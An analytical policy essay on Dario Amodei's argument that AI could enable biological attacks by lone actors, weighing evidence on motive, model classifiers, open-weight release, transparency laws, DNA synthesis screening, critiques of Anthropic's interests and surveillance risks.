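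Amodei's most general reply is that the motive needs to arise only once. That is enough if every attempt succeeds, but if only one serious attempt in a hundred does, it takes about 69 attempts to reach an even chance of at least one success. Unless AI makes success likely, the number of people who would start and keep going for months still matters a great deal.

Amodei also points out that people have already used language models in attacks, though not biological ones. Anthropic makes a related argument about terrorist groups, which were quick to take up encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media. Violent people are unlikely to refuse to use chatbots. But an attacker can ask a chatbot about a method already chosen in a few minutes, whereas Amodei's scenario requires someone to take up an unfamiliar method and follow instructions for weeks or months. The use of chatbots in other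 attacks is weak evidence that anyone would do this.

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". He answers that most people are busy and don't want to do it. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that experts who have the skills don't necessarily want to use a biological weapon. The United States awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in its modern history.

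This record supports Amodei's second premise, at least in its weaker form. It is less useful for judging the fourth, which is about people who have never had the chance to attack, because the people in the record who could have attacked were experts. Batalis notes that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is the main barrier. AI could remove that barrier, but better models will change much less if the main barrier is that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack.

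Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. With AI's help, a disgruntled postdoctoral researcher in virology is more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to cause harm. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That phrase describes what the work could have led to, and doesn't establish that the scientists wanted to hurt anyone.

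If these experts are right, AI adds to the danger more by helping the rare people who already have both the ability and the motive than by giving the ability to people who have only the motive. That could change as AI improves. In Righetti's model, people without biology PhDs make most of the expected attempts once AI is strong enough.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz sums up the propensity objection as "People Don't Do Things", and largely accepts it as a description of the past. He writes that those who seriously try to cause mass harm are rare and usually bad at it. But he worries that the damage follows a power law, a pattern in which a few events account for most of the total harm. Because there have been so few competent attempts, the first one that succeeds could be a catastrophe. If a disaster that would kill two million people had a 1% chance of happening each year,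 it would kill an average of 20,000 people a year, but most decades would pass without it.

Mowshowitz's reply addresses how bad an attack could be, but he gives no reason to think more people will attempt one. His reply does explain why Amodei can be alarmed even while betting that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. At a 1% risk each year, the chance of at least one attack in a decade is almost 10%.

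## How the argument is used in policy debates

If scarce skill has protected people from mass killing and AI ends that scarcity, something else has to stop those who want to kill. Amodei's remedies aim to block people from acting on that motive rather than to change it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for these remedies than for its warnings.

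US senators were receptive from the start. Reuters reported alarm from both parties at the July 2023 hearing. The Republican Josh Hawley called for safeguards, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat in the chair, wanted to "use this hearing to write laws". Blumenthal said this in his opening remarks, before Amodei testified. He was already talking about human extinction, but Amodei gave the senators a more specific danger to legislate against.

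### Safeguards on models

Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, flatly forbids helping to make biological weapons. Amodei accepts that users can trick any model into breaking its rules, so since mid-2025 Anthropic has also run classifiers as part of its ASL-3 protections. These are meant to stop detailed help that continues for weeks or months, so a user who extracts one alarming fact hasn't necessarily defeated them.

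In some models, the classifiers make up close to 5% of inference costs, the costs of running a model for its users. Amodei worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by defecting but everyone ends up worse off. If one of five companies selling equally capable models drops its classifiers, it keeps the savings while the public bears most of the added risk. The other four still pay for classifiers, but a patient attacker can use the fifth model. Companies also have a reason to keep classifiers that the comparison omits, since a company whose model helped a mass killer would face lawsuits and disgrace.

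Voluntary rules also depend on the company that writes them. Transformer noted in February 2026 that Anthropic still hadn't defined its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, although it had promised to do so by the time its models reached ASL-3.

Strict safeguards can also hinder honest biologists. David Manheim would go further than classifiers and leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of models' training data. He admits that this would make the models less useful for some research, but suspects the tradeoff is worth it.

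### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers in a trained model, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer then can't impose a classifier, ban a user or take the model back. If the motive for mass murder has to arise only once, as Amodei argues, permanently releasing a very capable model is a serious risk.

Biological design tools, specialised programs for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape, already pose this problem. Most are open source, and nobody can retract them. Transformer reports that the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it is openly available, which suggests that developers are not holding back the riskier ones.

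Defenders of open release ask how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with the internet and existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this added danger "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found too little research to establish it. They also argued that open models spread power more widely and let outsiders study how AI works. Amodei can't easily dismiss the point about power, since he lists AI companies among those who might use AI to seize it.

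For the models of mid-2025, the laboratory trial with 153 novices supports the defenders. But a developer who releases a model on today's evidence can't withdraw it if the evidence changes. Manheim's proposal might offer a compromise, because a gap in a model's knowledge remains after release. Someone with enough skill and data could fill the gap, but an untrained loner would find that hard.

### Transparency laws first

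Amodei wants governments to start by requiring AI companies to disclose their tests and safeguards, and to write stricter rules once the dangers are clearer. He is cautious partly because regulation imposes costs on companies that doubt the risk, and he sees "some chance they are right". He also warns that premature rules can require useless tests, which waste time and discredit later efforts. But he thinks the time for targeted legislation on biological weapons "may be approaching soon".

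Amodei's two examples of transparency legislation are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic supported. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

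Disclosure would help outsiders notice that a company had weakened its classifiers, but it wouldn't by itself make the company restore them. Incident reports are also of limited use against a contagious disease, which may be spreading before anyone files one.

The revenue threshold could become a problem as well. Amodei defends it by arguing that small companies are unlikely to build frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. But the level of capability needed to guide someone through making a weapon stays fixed while the frontier advances, so a small company could eventually afford to build a dangerous model that is well behind the frontier.

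Amodei generally doubts that countries will cooperate on AI, but he makes a partial exception for biological weapons. Treaties already ban their development, and he reasons that even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. To screen an order, a supplier checks it for dangerous sequences and confirms that the customer is legitimate. With the FBI's approval, a team at MIT placed test orders for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Kevin Esvelt, who led the team, told a Senate committee in July 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers filled the order. He also said that thousands of skilled people could already make infectious viruses from DNA on the market (Esvelt 2024), which is a reason to screen orders even if AI does not add to the risk.

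When Amodei cited the result in January 2026, no federal rule required screening. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that partly fills the gap. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

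The US policy on synthetic DNA is poorly suited to the danger Amodei describes, because it binds federally funded scientists, who are mostly the trained people he considers least likely to attack. It doesn't cover a disturbed loner without a federal grant, and a supplier that sells only to private customers doesn't have to screen anyone. Esvelt hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers, according to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The policy makes more sense as a safeguard against trained insiders such as Bruce Ivins.

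Congress has not yet extended screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in January, and it went to the Commerce Committee. A House bill followed on 31 August and is also in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. The House passed a third bill in July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025), but it supports voluntary standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

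Manheim told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis agreed, saying that money and effort would achieve the most if spent on basic gaps in biosecurity. Amodei supports mandatory screening but calls it a complement to safeguards on AI, not a substitute.

Combining safeguards on models with screening can stop more attackers than either would alone. If safeguards stop 90% of would-be attackers and screening stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get past both. But AI may also help people evade screening. If screening stops only half of those who get past the safeguards, 5% get through instead of 1%.

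Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers improve them. They work for Sentinel Bio, which backs screening and helped fund the novice trial. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also predicts that current methods, which check orders against lists of known threats, will miss AI-generated biological agents over time.

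Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that screening also leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too. Amodei favours such defences but expects less of them, because a disease spreads by itself while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people.

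### Whether Anthropic gains from the warning

Some critics suggest that Amodei's warnings about AI serve Anthropic's interests. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in Paris in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. That October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors. In November Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge about rules for open models. None of them was responding to the argument about ability and motive. Huang was talking largely about Amodei's forecasts of job losses, and LeCun about Anthropic's report of a cyberattack.

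Amodei called Huang's description an "outrageous lie" in a podcast interview and said he had never claimed that only Anthropic should build AI. In the essay, he points out that classifiers reduce Anthropic's profit margins and that the laws the company supported exempt smaller companies. He admits it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to warn about AI companies, and says their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

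The exemption is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but not to LeCun's criticism. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is most reasonable on this point, because the company sells access to Claude and doesn't publish the model's weights. Limits on open release would therefore do little harm to its business and could remove cheaper alternatives.

Anthropic has less to gain from DNA screening, although the cost would fall on another industry. Amodei signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organise. The other signatories include the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper on marginal risk, and the head of policy at EleutherAI, a group that releases open models.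 The letter calls the evidence on present-day risk from AI "genuinely mixed" and says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". People who reject Amodei's forecasts or distrust his company can therefore still support screening.

Executives of DNA companies also signed, and companies that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to pay for screening too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the challenges for screening policy. Huang isn't a neutral critic either, since Amodei wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

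Amodei's interests are a reason to want outside evidence where the public would otherwise have to trust Anthropic, especially on how much its models help an attacker, but they don't prove that any of his premises is false. They matter much less to the claim that skilled people rarely want to kill, because anyone can study the history of terrorism.

### The risk of a surveillance state

Amodei concedes that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state", but his own reasoning could encourage such a state. If a single willing person is enough to carry out a mass killing, and that person may be an unknown loner, then watching known suspects is not enough. Bostrom followed the same logic in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He imagined everyone wearing a device that continuously records what they do, and considered whether such surveillance might be necessary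 if destruction became easy enough.

Searching a whole population for a rare motive would also work badly. Suppose that 300 people in a country of 300 million would attempt mass murder, and that an AI system correctly flags 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 297 would-be killers and about 3 million innocent people, or roughly 10,000 for each would-be killer.

Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate". He worries that the US government could lawfully record conversations in public places and use AI to work out citizens' attitudes and loyalties from them. To prevent that, he would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

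The barriers he favours are much narrower, since they check what people ask a model to do or what DNA they order. They still involve some monitoring of people who have done nothing wrong. Classifiers examine ordinary users' exchanges with models, and DNA suppliers will keep customer records for years. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police.
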